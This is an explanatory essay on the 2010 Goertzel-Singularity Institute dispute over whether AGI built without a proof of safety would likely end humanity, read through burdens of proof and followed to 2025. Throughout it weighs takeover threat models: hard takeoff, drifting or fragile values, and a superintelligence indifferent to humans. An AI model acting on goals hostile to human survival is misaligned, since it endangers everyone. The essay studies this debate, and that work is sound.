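# Who had to prove what: the burden of proof in the 2010 dispute over dangerous AGI

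## What was the 2010 dispute, and what is a burden of proof?

In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in California, argued in public about the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can reason and act across most of the tasks humans can do. Many of the Institute's supporters believed that building an AGI without first proving its design safe would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel, who was trying to build one, thought they had never given a good argument for this. Some of them replied that he could not be sure his own project was safe. Much of the dispute was therefore about who had to provide evidence, and what people should believe and do until someone provided it.

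### The people and their terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) and was its best-known writer. He and his colleagues called an AGI "Friendly AI" if it was designed to reliably benefit humans and not destroy them. They wanted the theory of such a design finished before anyone switched on a working AGI, mainly because of the possibility of a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence. A program good enough at programming could improve its own code, and each improved version could do the same. If this took only days, the builders would have no chance to correct a mistake and try again.

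Most of the argument for this was on LessWrong, a group blog and forum about human reasoning where Yudkowsky had published several hundred posts known as "the sequences". He no longer ran the Institute day to day. In August 2010 he told readers that Michael Vassar was leading it, and that he himself led only on questions such as the form of an AI's goal system.

Goertzel knew these people well. He ran a company, Novamente, and an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, and he had argued with Yudkowsky on email lists for years. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly funded OpenCog's launch. Goertzel became the Institute's Director of Research, though he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The arrangement faded after Vassar took over, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In 2010 the Institute's admirers told him that OpenCog, which the Institute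 had helped to launch, might kill everyone.

### From August 2010 to 2012

The first demand for evidence came from a LessWrong member writing as XiXiDu, who posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* in August 2010. XiXiDu complained of an elaborate structure of probability estimates with no visible supporting data. The post drew more than 500 comments. Yudkowsky replied with a reading list and wrote bluntly, "Suspending judgment is not a realistic policy." He had a point, since people who decline to estimate the danger still have to choose whether to give money and whether to build AGI. But the need to choose does not show that any particular estimate is a good one.

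Goertzel drew criticism with a fundraising pitch on his blog. *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (2010), posted on 10 October, explained how 33 people and about $25 million could produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the abilities of a small child, in perhaps five years. An anonymous commenter was glad that he lacked the money. Another apologetically hoped he would fail, because humanity's existence seemed "a bit more important" than his life's work. A third told him that going ahead without complete certainty of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel asked several times for a link to the argument behind these views, and was unimpressed by the links he got. The exchange made at least one reader, who had previously heard only the Institute's side, want to look at that side more critically.

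Goertzel then received private emails asking for a fuller reply, and on 29 October he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that advancing to AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He said he had found no clear argument for it anywhere. He objected to this view, which some of the Institute's researchers and many of its followers held, but not to the Institute's existence or most of its work.

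Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated hard takeoff with Yudkowsky two years earlier, gave a short verdict in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* that sided wholly with neither. On 30 October a long thread, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), opened on LessWrong. Members disagreed about whether any single document set out the case, and about what it meant to call catastrophe the "default". One of them asked whether the Scary Idea was an official position of the Institute. That question deserved more attention than the thread gave it, because someone has to carry a burden of proof, and a claim found mainly in comment sections has no obvious owner.

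XiXiDu posted again on 1 November, asking in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* for the reasoning and the numbers in one place. Goertzel predicted in the comments that if anyone wrote the argument out formally, it would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI.

In 2011 people who advise donors took up the questions. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Institute in February and asked what GiveWell should tell the Institute's existing supporters. GiveWell also published another conversation from that year, in which the investor Jaan Tallinn put the chance of a hard takeoff this century "in double digits". He thought people who disagreed should spend a day or so going through the evidence behind their estimates together. Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, took part and suggested that research at large technology firms might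 change everyone's opinion of intelligent systems within a few years.

In February 2012, Goertzel set out his middle course in print in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). He and Pitt thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, but denied that the only choices left were to throttle the research or proceed recklessly. By then he was also debating the Institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, in a series of letters, the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). In March he told Muehlhauser that the 2010 post still reflected his opinion, and that a staff member, Michael Anissimov, had promised him a systematic argument and never sent it. Muehlhauser said he too had complained that the argument hadn't been written up, and pointed to two papers he had since co-written. The dialogue prompted a LessWrong member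 to try to supply the missing argument in a draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. In 2013 the Institute, under its new name, collected the exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky in a book, MIRI (2013), which includes a transcript of their 2011 debate.

### Burden, presumption and standard of proof

Philosophers who study argument mostly agree on what a burden of proof is. Bodlović (2020) describes it as the obligation to support a position once someone else in the discussion challenges, rejects or contradicts it. A practical way to find out who has the burden is to ask who would lose the point if everybody stopped talking.

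The disputants sometimes used the term themselves. Under XiXiDu's November post, one commenter asked what Yudkowsky and his allies thought of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction of a war over superhuman machines, and how they thought such a war could be avoided. Another objected that the burden of proof should not fall on them, since de Garis had told a story without justifying it. The first commenter replied that being curious was hardly an attempt to create a burden. Both were roughly right about the rule, which is that people have to support what they assert but don't take on a burden by only asking a question. In practice the distinction was rarely clear, because most of the people asking questions in 2010 had opinions too.

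A burden of proof goes with a presumption, which is what people take as true, or do, until someone meets the burden of showing otherwise. The standard of proof is how strong the reasons must be to meet that burden.

A criminal trial uses all three. The court presumes that the accused is innocent and the prosecutor carries the burden, so if the prosecutor brings no evidence, the accused goes free without having to offer a defence. The standard is high, because the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the jurors have heard all the evidence and think it about 80% likely that a man stole a coat, they should acquit him. If the shop then sues him for the price of the coat in a common-law country, it only has to show that its claim is more likely true than false, so it should win on the same evidence.

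In drug licensing, the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to sell a new medicine. It has to show the regulator, usually through controlled trials, that the medicine works and that its risks are acceptable, and it can't sell the medicine until it does. If the evidence is inconclusive, the application fails, whereas a criminal defendant would be acquitted.

These two arrangements differ because people fear different mistakes. Most would rather let some thieves go than jail the innocent, and would rather wait for a good medicine than take a bad one. Both rules govern decisions rather than beliefs, so a juror may acquit a man she thinks is guilty, and a regulator may reject a pill he suspects is harmless. Theorists call such presumptions practical, and distinguish them from cognitive presumptions, which concern what is normally the case. For example, someone who hears that an animal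 is a bird assumes that it can fly until told it is a penguin. Bodlović points out that the two kinds of presumption involve different notions of burden of proof. "AGI is dangerous by default" could be a cognitive presumption about how such machines would normally turn out, or a practical one about how to treat them until more is known.

Goertzel and those who agreed with him treated the Scary Idea as an accusation, which the accuser must prove. His critics treated OpenCog like a new medicine, whose maker must show that it is safe before it can be licensed. Each side could cite a respected institution that follows its rule, but this couldn't settle the dispute, because the choice of rule depends on whether it would be worse to block a safe project or to allow a dangerous one, and they disagreed about that too.

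The dispute also had no judge. In court, a rule assigns the burden before the hearing starts, and someone has the authority to end the hearing. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports scholars' doubts about applying the legal model to ordinary argument, but makes a modest case that the two share enough underlying structure for the comparison to be instructive. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) distinguishes five types of burden and four standards of proof. The most useful distinction here is an old one between the burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence so that the issue gets a hearing at all, and the burden of persuasion, the duty to have convinced the decision-maker by the end. When Goertzel asked for a link, he was asking the Institute's supporters to meet the burden of production.

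Without a judge, it is easy to treat the other side's silence as a win. Walton's *Burden of Proof* connects the subject with several traditional fallacies, including the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of proof against a claim as proof for it. Both camps risked making this mistake. The lack of proof that AGI is deadly is evidence that it is safe only if people have looked hard in places where evidence of danger would have turned up. The same applies to the lack of proof that AGI is safe.

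### Three burdens that ran together

When people in these threads demanded that the other side prove its case, they could mean at least three things. They might want the argument written down, with its premises and steps, so that critics could attack it. They might want reasons good enough to justify a degree of belief, such as "highly likely" or "one in a thousand". Or they might want a justification for an action, whether building an AGI or telling other people not to.

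A person can meet one of these burdens and fail another. Suppose three volunteers in a drug trial die in the same week, and the doctor in charge stops the doses. She can state her reasoning in a sentence. The volunteers were old and already ill, so she cannot justify believing that the drug probably killed them, and she would be wrong to tell their families that it had. But she can justify pausing the doses for two weeks, because the pause would do little harm and a fourth death would be far worse.

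Hanson's comment on Goertzel's post shows the opposite, that someone can expect unfriendly AI and still not favor trying to prevent it. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he expected the world economy to speed up suddenly, with machines supplying most of the intelligence, and he thought competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours. "So in this sense I see a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely", he wrote. Yet he saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon, because he thought prevention might require a world government, which he considered the greater risk. Hanson already half believed that unfriendly AI was coming, so anyone who wanted him to support prevention would still have had to argue for prevention itself.

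Goertzel noticed the slide between belief and action in the comments on his own blog. He complained that the Institute's supporters open arguments by claiming that an AGI without a safety guarantee is more than 99% certain to kill everyone. When he asks for the argument, they fall back on saying that he cannot be sure it won't. He was right that these are different claims. The second is a far weaker statement about the world, though it might still be enough to support a demand for caution, as it was for the doctor. In that thread, commenters under different names made the two claims, one as a prediction and the other as a proposed rule for engineers, so it is possible that nobody had changed position.

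Goertzel also had a duty to set out his argument. He was asking funders for $25 million based on a 900-page book manuscript. He admitted that the manuscript was too long to expect a donor to read and that it did not irrefutably prove the project would succeed. His critics were referring him to several hundred blog posts, and each side thought the other was asking it to read an unreasonable amount.

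Both sides had the burden of justifying their beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand is making a claim about the world, just like someone who puts it at 99%. Goertzel accepted this in his November 2010 comment, when he predicted that a formal analysis would leave the probabilities so spread out that nobody could say with confidence whether an AGI without a proof of safety would end badly. If he was right, neither side could justify its belief, and whether to keep building would depend on which mistake would be worse.

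## What did Goertzel say the Institute had to show?

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel worded the claim he was attacking in two ways. In the rough version, anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to cause "an involuntary end to the human race". The more careful version, a few paragraphs later, covers only people who go ahead without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI". The word "involuntary" matters because Goertzel wanted to avoid an end that people had not chosen. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself one day and wanted other people to have the same choice.

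Both versions include the words "highly likely", so that is what the Institute would have had to show. But later in the same post Goertzel put the claim more strongly, writing that an AGI without a safety proof is "almost sure to kill us all", and in 2012 he used "almost certain". Someone who puts the risk at 75% might accept "highly likely" but should reject "almost certain", so refuting the stronger claim doesn't refute the weaker one. Goertzel had some excuse, because he had heard people close to the Institute make the stronger claim.

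### The four premises

Goertzel said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument, so he put one together from remarks he had often heard. He stressed that he wasn't quoting anyone. His reconstruction has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
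3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense if you accept its premises. He accepted none of them outright, though some of his reasons were much stronger than others.

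Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. His one reservation was that a machine with a broad enough understanding of the world might come to feel connected to other minds and be unwilling to crush them, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. His more serious objection, which he pressed in later years, was that nobody is proposing to build a mind at random.

Goertzel doubted that human value is fragile, because it has changed over time, already takes many forms, and will probably go on changing alongside AGI. This is his weakest reply, because all the variety he pointed to occurs among creatures with human brains, who mostly still want food, company and something to do. We can infer little from it about a machine that has copied most of what people care about but missed something.

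Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible and couldn't estimate the odds with any confidence, but he considered it very unlikely until some AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He also expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, so people would have time to see it coming.

Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff without a proof was to be lethal. The probability would depend on features of the machine that researchers had yet to identify. His uncertainty is no more evidence against the premise than for it.

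The claims about random minds and fragile values are really reasons for thinking that a takeoff would be lethal. So the chance of catastrophe by this route is the chance of a hard takeoff, multiplied by the chance that a hard takeoff without a proof kills everyone. For the product to reach 80%, both numbers have to be at least 80%. But suppose that all anyone can honestly say is that each number lies somewhere between 10% and 90%. Then the product could be anything from 1% to 81%. (The calculation leaves out disasters that need no takeoff. Goertzel worried more about one of these, in which malicious people use early AGIs for mass destruction.)

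### Possible and likely

Goertzel expected someone to reply that the Scary Idea might be true even though nobody had rigorously shown it. He answered that pointing out a frightening possibility is very different from having an argument that it is likely. He accepted the possibility, and agreed with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that AGI is a potential "existential risk", which in the worst case could wipe out humanity. But he still wanted the Institute to give an argument that the Scary Idea was likely to be true.

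He was strict because the Institute, unlike him, was telling a whole research field that it was bound to kill everybody if it succeeded. He saw nothing wrong with holding radical ideas that most of one's respected peers reject, and he called his own approach to AGI somewhat radical. He also noted that a researcher who fully believed the Scary Idea would have to give up practical AGI projects and stop publishing theory about how to build AGI.

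This is a good reply to a forecast, and a very good one to the commenter who had brought up the Holocaust, but it is a weaker reply to a warning. If an engineer tells a crew that the bridge they are standing on may be about to fall, the crew don't usually ask her for a probability before getting off, and she isn't accusing them of anything. How much evidence people want depends partly on how much they would lose by acting. Leaving a bridge takes a minute, whereas the Institute's supporters were asking Goertzel to give up his life's work.

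Goertzel suggested that an alien race might be watching us and waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333, at which point it will swoop down and either eat us or merge with us. No formal proof can rule this out, and nobody can meaningfully estimate the odds. He asked whether it was any more outlandish than the Scary Idea. He used the example in a passage about proofs of safety, to show that even a proven design could run into something its proof had left out. But the example also counts against the argument that he couldn't be sure AGI won't kill everyone. If that uncertainty were enough reason to stop AGI, the possibility of the aliens would be enough reason to stop anything that makes minds much cleverer, including the Institute's own Friendly AI.

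The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Nothing connects the aliens to the number 333, and it is just as easy to imagine aliens who will eat us if we fail to reach it, so the two stories cancel out and neither is a reason to do anything. The Institute's supporters told a story in which each step leads to the next, starting from a machine that Goertzel was trying to build. He had called one of its premises reasonably plausible and agreed that a hard takeoff was possible. The alien example shows that a bare possibility isn't enough to stop a project, but the danger from AGI may be more than that and still fall short of "highly likely". A 10% chance of extinction would fall in that range, and Goertzel's distinction doesn't help us decide what to do about it.

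### Building without knowing the odds

Goertzel's own position needed support too. He accepted that AGI could kill everyone and had no confident estimate of how likely that was, but he wanted to keep building it. Ignorance of the odds can't justify this alone, because the odds might not be low.

He came close to conceding the point in his comment under *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, when he predicted that the probabilities would be too spread out to support either the Scary Idea or complacency. The multiplication above shows how this could happen. But a wide spread doesn't make the risk small. Suppose someone thinks every value from 10% to 90% is equally likely for each of the two numbers, and treats them as independent. Each then averages 50% and their product averages 25%, so this person would have to bet as though the chance of catastrophe were one in four. The ranges are only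 an illustration, and Goertzel might have preferred lower ones, but then he would have been making an estimate and would have needed to argue for it.

Someone who replied to his comment agreed with both halves of the prediction and asked a more useful question. If, to nearly everyone's enormous surprise, Goertzel's design was close to producing an artificial toddler, would that raise or lower the chance that the world turns out all right in the long run, given both benefits and risks? Goertzel could answer this without an exact probability of doom, but he would have to compare a future with his project to one without it.

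Goertzel argued for building AGI partly because he thought delay would do harm. Many people die every day, and he thought advanced AGI could cure diseases and help control the dangers of other technologies. He proposed, half joking, that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma". He also said that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his career. That weakens his argument about delay, because if other people are going to build AGI anyway, his decision to build it or not would hardly affect his grandmother's chances of survival.

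He later weakened the point about delay. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) wrote that it mattered a great deal to him personally whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, since he probably wouldn't live to see the later date. He admitted that it might not make much difference to society as a whole, though he didn't find this fully convincing, because humanity might need AGI's help to survive until 2300. But that argument depends on the relative size of several unknown risks, so it has the same difficulty.

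The best defense of Goertzel is that he was fairly confident about the stage he had reached. He couldn't estimate how things would go after a hard takeoff, but he wasn't proposing to start one. He wanted to build artificial toddlers and robot maids, study them, and leave humanity to decide later, with better knowledge, whether to create a superhuman AI or pause. He thought a takeoff was very unlikely to begin from anything less than a highly intelligent machine, so he could keep working on toddlers while admitting that he didn't know how creating a superhuman AI would turn out.

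This is a reasonable position, but Goertzel would have had to defend two further claims. The first is that early systems would be safe from takeoff. The Institute's supporters denied this, and he offered little support for it beyond his own judgement as a builder. The second is that people could stop before building systems that might take off, which was difficult to defend because he had just said that the human race would not stop. Perhaps better evidence would change people's minds by then. Even so, his argument only justifies work up to that point, and he would have to make a new case for going further.

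### What would have satisfied him

In April 2011 Goertzel discussed the risks of superintelligence with Anissimov in *H+ Magazine*, and this time Goertzel made the bold claim. He was sure that he could design a working "AI Nanny", a machine smarter than humans that would watch over them and keep dangerous technologies in check. When Anissimov challenged his confidence, Goertzel argued that a nanny would take less understanding than a full Friendly AI, whose goals would have to stay stable while it repeatedly rewrote itself. That seems right, but building a nanny could still be extremely hard. Goertzel had refused to accept the Institute's confidence as an argument, so he couldn't expect Anissimov to accept his.

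In the letters of early 2012, Goertzel was most exact about what he wanted. He told Muehlhauser that the argument didn't have to be mathematical, as Yudkowsky had pointed out to him several times. A careful piece of analytic philosophy would do, and he gave as a model a paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued step by step that a technological Singularity is plausible within the next couple of centuries. In the same exchange, Goertzel said he would do something else with his time if someone gave him a rational argument that his work was "most probably going to be destructive to humanity".

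That is the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil lawsuit. It is easier to meet than "almost certain", and Goertzel deserves some credit for committing himself to it. But it is a strange threshold for this decision. Taken literally, it means he would keep working on OpenCog even if a sound argument showed a 40% chance that it would kill everyone.

He also described the retreat that had annoyed him in 2010. That year Anna Salamon, who worked with the Institute, gave a guest lecture to a class he taught with his father at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. He asked her why, and she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that people like him meant to give the machine friendly-looking goals and a roughly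 humanlike design, and then raise it with care. She answered that he must at least admit the risk wasn't zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with five other people linked to the Institute, including Yudkowsky and Vassar.

In his blog comments, different people had made the strong claim and the weak one, but here, if he remembered correctly, Salamon made both in a single conversation. She may have done so honestly, believing both claims and turning to the weaker one because it was enough for the caution she wanted. But someone who does this should say that they have stopped defending the stronger claim, which in this case was the one the students had heard first.

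Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a common intuition with no such argument behind it. Muehlhauser promised to write up clear arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. He also said right away that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. This was nearly a full concession on the burden of production, though he said "view" where Goertzel had said "intuition", and so did not admit that the idea had nothing behind it. His statement also partly settled whose claim it was, which LessWrong's members had been unsure about in 2010.

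One of the papers Muehlhauser had pointed Goertzel to, which Muehlhauser wrote with Salamon, said of the danger only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. Goertzel thought this almost obvious. It was again only a claim about what was possible, and he complained that Institute people told him something far more extreme in person.

A LessWrong reader who commented on the letters found it strange that anyone called the argument unwritten, and summarized it in a few lines. The commenter argued that a hard takeoff would make an AI enormously powerful and that its goals would become permanently fixed during the takeoff. Unless those goals included every value that matters to humans, the results would be horrible, and an AI would have little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself. This version doesn't mention random minds, so Goertzel's usual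 objection doesn't apply. But it assumes a hard takeoff and gives no reason to think that leaving out any single value would be horrible. Laying out the argument this way shows critics where it needs support, which was part of what Goertzel had asked for, but that support was still missing.

That spring, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel said the thesis might be true, but asked who cares about possibility "in principle". He wanted to know which combinations were likely, and proposed that in practice intelligence and goals depend on each other in subtle ways. He based this mainly on a strong feeling that a superintelligence wouldn't have a really stupid goal, such as filling the cosmos with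 Mickey Mice. Muehlhauser thought a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want, because human wants are complex and fragile, and humans are confused about them.

In his last letter, Goertzel wrote that Muehlhauser and his colleagues had strong intuitions, but that their arguments supported only the weaker conclusion that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone. He admitted that his own case had the same limit. He strongly felt that OpenCog would work and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that this was plausible.

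He added that in a modern democracy people need much less confidence to try something than to stop others from trying it. A rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project. Getting someone else's work banned takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. (He acknowledged that Muehlhauser hadn't asked for a ban.)

This description is mostly right, and it explains why Goertzel could accept a stalemate. If neither side proved its case, he could go on building, but that doesn't show that he should. People can usually try things on a hunch because failure does little damage, and much of it falls on them. Someone who wants to open a nuclear power station faces stricter rules. Goertzel could claim the ordinary freedom to experiment only if a failed AGI would do limited damage, and the Institute's supporters thought the damage would be unlimited.

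### From 2015 to 2025

Muehlhauser had told Goertzel to expect good things from Bostrom's forthcoming book. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was the kind of careful philosophical treatment Goertzel had been asking for. In his review, Goertzel said that Bostrom presented the Scary Idea more rigorously than anyone at the Institute had, but that his arguments weren't any stronger. He summarized them in three steps: many possible minds would be much more powerful than humans and indifferent to them; the AGIs that humans create will be minds of this kind; and such machines will probably do bad things to people. He wrote "possible/highly probable" in brackets in the second step because he thought Bostrom had an argument only for "possible".

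Goertzel admitted that Bostrom never says outright that ordinary research would probably produce an AGI that kills everyone, but he thought Bostrom implied it. For example, Bostrom called one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" although, in Goertzel's reading, he argued there only that doom was plausible. This complaint is slightly odd from someone who wanted people to claim no more than they could support. If Bostrom never asserted that doom was probable, he didn't have to prove it, though Goertzel could fairly say that readers would end up believing it.

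By the time of the review, Goertzel accepted much of the view that Bostrom shared with Yudkowsky. He summarised it as six tenets and tended to agree with four: that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a very likely route to it, that humans will mostly find it very hard to predict where such machines will end up, and that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He partly agreed that a self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values. He mostly rejected the remaining tenet, that this would quite likely end the human race.

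In 2010 Goertzel doubted that the values of a roughly humanlike machine would drift into something hostile. By 2015 he expected its goals to drift, and was half persuaded that they would end up far from human ones. This weakens his point that nobody builds random minds, since a friendly starting point is less reassuring if the friendliness probably won't last. He still insisted that the descendants of a machine that humans had taught wouldn't be random either. Apart from that, he had to hope that a powerful and indifferent machine would leave people alone, perhaps by going somewhere they couldn't detect. He said we can't know whether it would, any more than ants can predict whether humans moving onto a new continent will destroy their colonies.

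He had also become more sympathetic to the idea that value is fragile, which he now said Yudkowsky had argued "elegantly". One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into grins. Goertzel thought this was mainly a problem for AIs that maximise an explicit goal, and less of one for systems that absorb human values by dealing with people. Yet in the same review he called his own project, OpenCog, "far more goal-driven than any human being". That made his argument harder to apply to OpenCog, although he explained that its formal goals would guide the system without rigidly controlling it.

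Goertzel thought the chance of advanced AGI killing everyone was "not that high", and the chance of AGI saving people from terrorists with other advanced technologies "pretty high". Elsewhere in the review he said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no rational basis for estimating such odds, and were only expressing intuitions when they wrote "probably". The same must be true of his own "not that high". In 2010 he could say that he didn't know how a takeoff would turn out, but in the review he had an estimate of his own to defend.

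He also cited the proactionary principle, the transhumanist philosopher Max More's rule for deciding under this kind of uncertainty. It protects people's freedom to innovate and requires anyone who proposes restrictions to account for their downsides, including lost opportunities. But it also favours measures in proportion to both the probability and the size of a harm. Goertzel saw that Bostrom could use this to defend extreme measures even if disaster wasn't very likely.

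In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that OpenAI and other major companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Goertzel quickly wrote a rebuttal, which Clark (2025) recommended to a mailing list on 1 October in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*.

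Goertzel said that *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* had largely the same upshot as his 2010 post. He agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but still saw no rational reason to think extinction likely. But he now expected human-level AGI around 2029 or a little sooner, and he offered some evidence for his view of the risk. He said that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans have wider sympathies than most other mammals. He also said that developers can meaningfully influence how large language models behave by training them.

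The comparison between animals is weak, because mammals also nurse their young, which may explain their warmth better than their intelligence does. The evidence from language models is more relevant. It gives some support to Goertzel's hope that people can teach a machine good values, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings good values with it. If training can push a model's behaviour in different directions, its values seem to depend on the training, which is closer to Bostrom's view than to Goertzel's. Goertzel also believed that language models lack the architecture needed for AGI, which limits what we can learn about AGI from them.

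One reader told Goertzel that he had misdescribed the book by writing that it treats beneficial AGI as impossible. The book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current technologies. The difference could matter to Goertzel, who was building a system called Hyperon that he described as very different from language models. The careful wording of the Scary Idea in 2010 had also made an exception for designs with a proof of safety.

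Goertzel changed his mind most about what people could still do if he turned out to be wrong. In 2010 he had imagined humanity studying early AGIs and perhaps deciding to pause, and the best defence of his building AGI without knowing the odds relied on that option. By 2025 he considered halting development "next to impossible". He now said the danger to worry about most was that fear-mongering would drive AGI underground to the least scrupulous developers or hand control of it to a small elite. By the rule he had applied to the Institute since 2010, he had to show that this harm was likely, but he mostly just asserted it.

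By then other people who build AI were repeating his old complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in November that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closer than anything else to a canonical case. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in December for the legal and security site Lawfare and, as his title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* indicates, did not think Yudkowsky and Soares had settled the matter.

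## What did supporters and donors ask to see, and did they get it?

Goertzel could continue his work whether or not anyone answered him, but the Institute's donors were giving money based on the conclusion. At least one of them had asked to see the reasoning before Goertzel did. In August 2010, XiXiDu told someone on LessWrong who thought he hadn't read enough, "I'm not asking for arguments. I know them. I donate." He wanted something he could show to academics. He had tried to interest a few of them in the site, and they told him they had found plenty of argument but no references.

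### The castle in the air

XiXiDu accepted that the Institute's claims were consistent with each other, but it worried him that a good novel is consistent too. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he called the Institute's estimates a castle in the air. He compared them with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly branches into different versions of itself. He thought most people wouldn't base further predictions on that interpretation without more evidence, even if it were the only one that made sense. Superhuman AI might likewise be a reasonable speculation, but the Institute had based a whole movement on it.

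XiXiDu was right that an argument can easily be consistent, but he sometimes wrote as though only experiments could provide the further support it needed. A commenter asked who would be insane enough to experiment with destroying the world, and said that XiXiDu could insist on reasoning that fits known physics but wasn't entitled to observations of machines smarter than humans, because there weren't any. This seems fair. An engineer can show that a bridge will fall without building it, because people have tested her theory on other bridges. XiXiDu could still ask which tested knowledge supported each step of the argument about AI.

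Another commenter tried to supply evidence. The chess program Rybka was rated 3265, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov at his best. A program that breeds designs by trial and error had produced a working circuit with parts that were connected to nothing, and the circuit failed without them. XiXiDu replied that this came closer to evidence than anything earlier commenters had offered. The examples do show that machines can far outperform people at particular tasks.

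Someone also suggested a small test of whether a machine could rapidly improve itself. A compiler translates code into instructions for a computer, and a good one makes the code run faster. Running a compiler on its own code makes the compiler a little faster but doesn't lead to explosive improvement. The person who raised this called it weak evidence, and someone else pointed out that a compiler must not change what a program does, which limits how much it can gain. XiXiDu had wanted this sort of discussion, but few outsiders would find it in such a long thread.

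Besides his remark about suspending judgment, Yudkowsky pointed XiXiDu six times to his debate with Hanson. He was busy preparing for a conference and asked readers to find the links. He also said XiXiDu had mistaken a conclusion for a premise, since several separate lines of argument led to a hard takeoff. Most such predictions, he said, were "antipredictions", which only deny that one narrow outcome will occur. He suggested picturing a future in which AIs improve themselves explosively and one in which they don't, and asking which makes more sense.

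This advice is useful because people who doubt one story often forget to doubt the alternative. But XiXiDu's complaint was that he couldn't trust his own judgment of what made sense. The reading list had a similar problem, since Hanson knew the arguments as well as anyone and remained unconvinced. A beginner who read the debate would learn the arguments but still not know who was right.

Yudkowsky also said that donors should multiply the good each charity could do by the probability that its claims are true, and give everything to the one with the highest result per dollar. XiXiDu asked where the formulas and variables were. Someone told him, "I think you just want a brochure," which most charities have. XiXiDu's question was natural, because donors can't apply the rule without numbers for the Institute and at least one other charity.

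### The November list

By 1 November XiXiDu had turned his complaint into a detailed request. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* he asked the Institute, or anyone else who believed the Scary Idea, for a concise, mathematical paper on how they had decided to put Friendly AI first. He wanted their probabilities and why they chose those numbers. The nine topics he listed for the paper included how AI compared with other threats to human survival, what harm slowing research might cause, and whether a very clever machine could do much damage without advanced nanotechnology. He also wanted to know what the Institute expected AGI researchers to do.

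XiXiDu gave two examples of what he wanted. Hanson had estimated the chance that we live in a computer simulation, and the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok had explained how they judged the value of deflecting asteroids. There isn't much more data on either subject than on AGI, so what he asked for could be done.

One commenter replied that there were no data from which to derive the numbers. You could break the danger into parts and assign each a probability, but every probability would be an intuitive guess, accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Better data would arrive only after AGI had either destroyed us or not. The commenter thought this was why the Institute gave no numbers, since such guesses would only give people who had already made up their minds something to attack.

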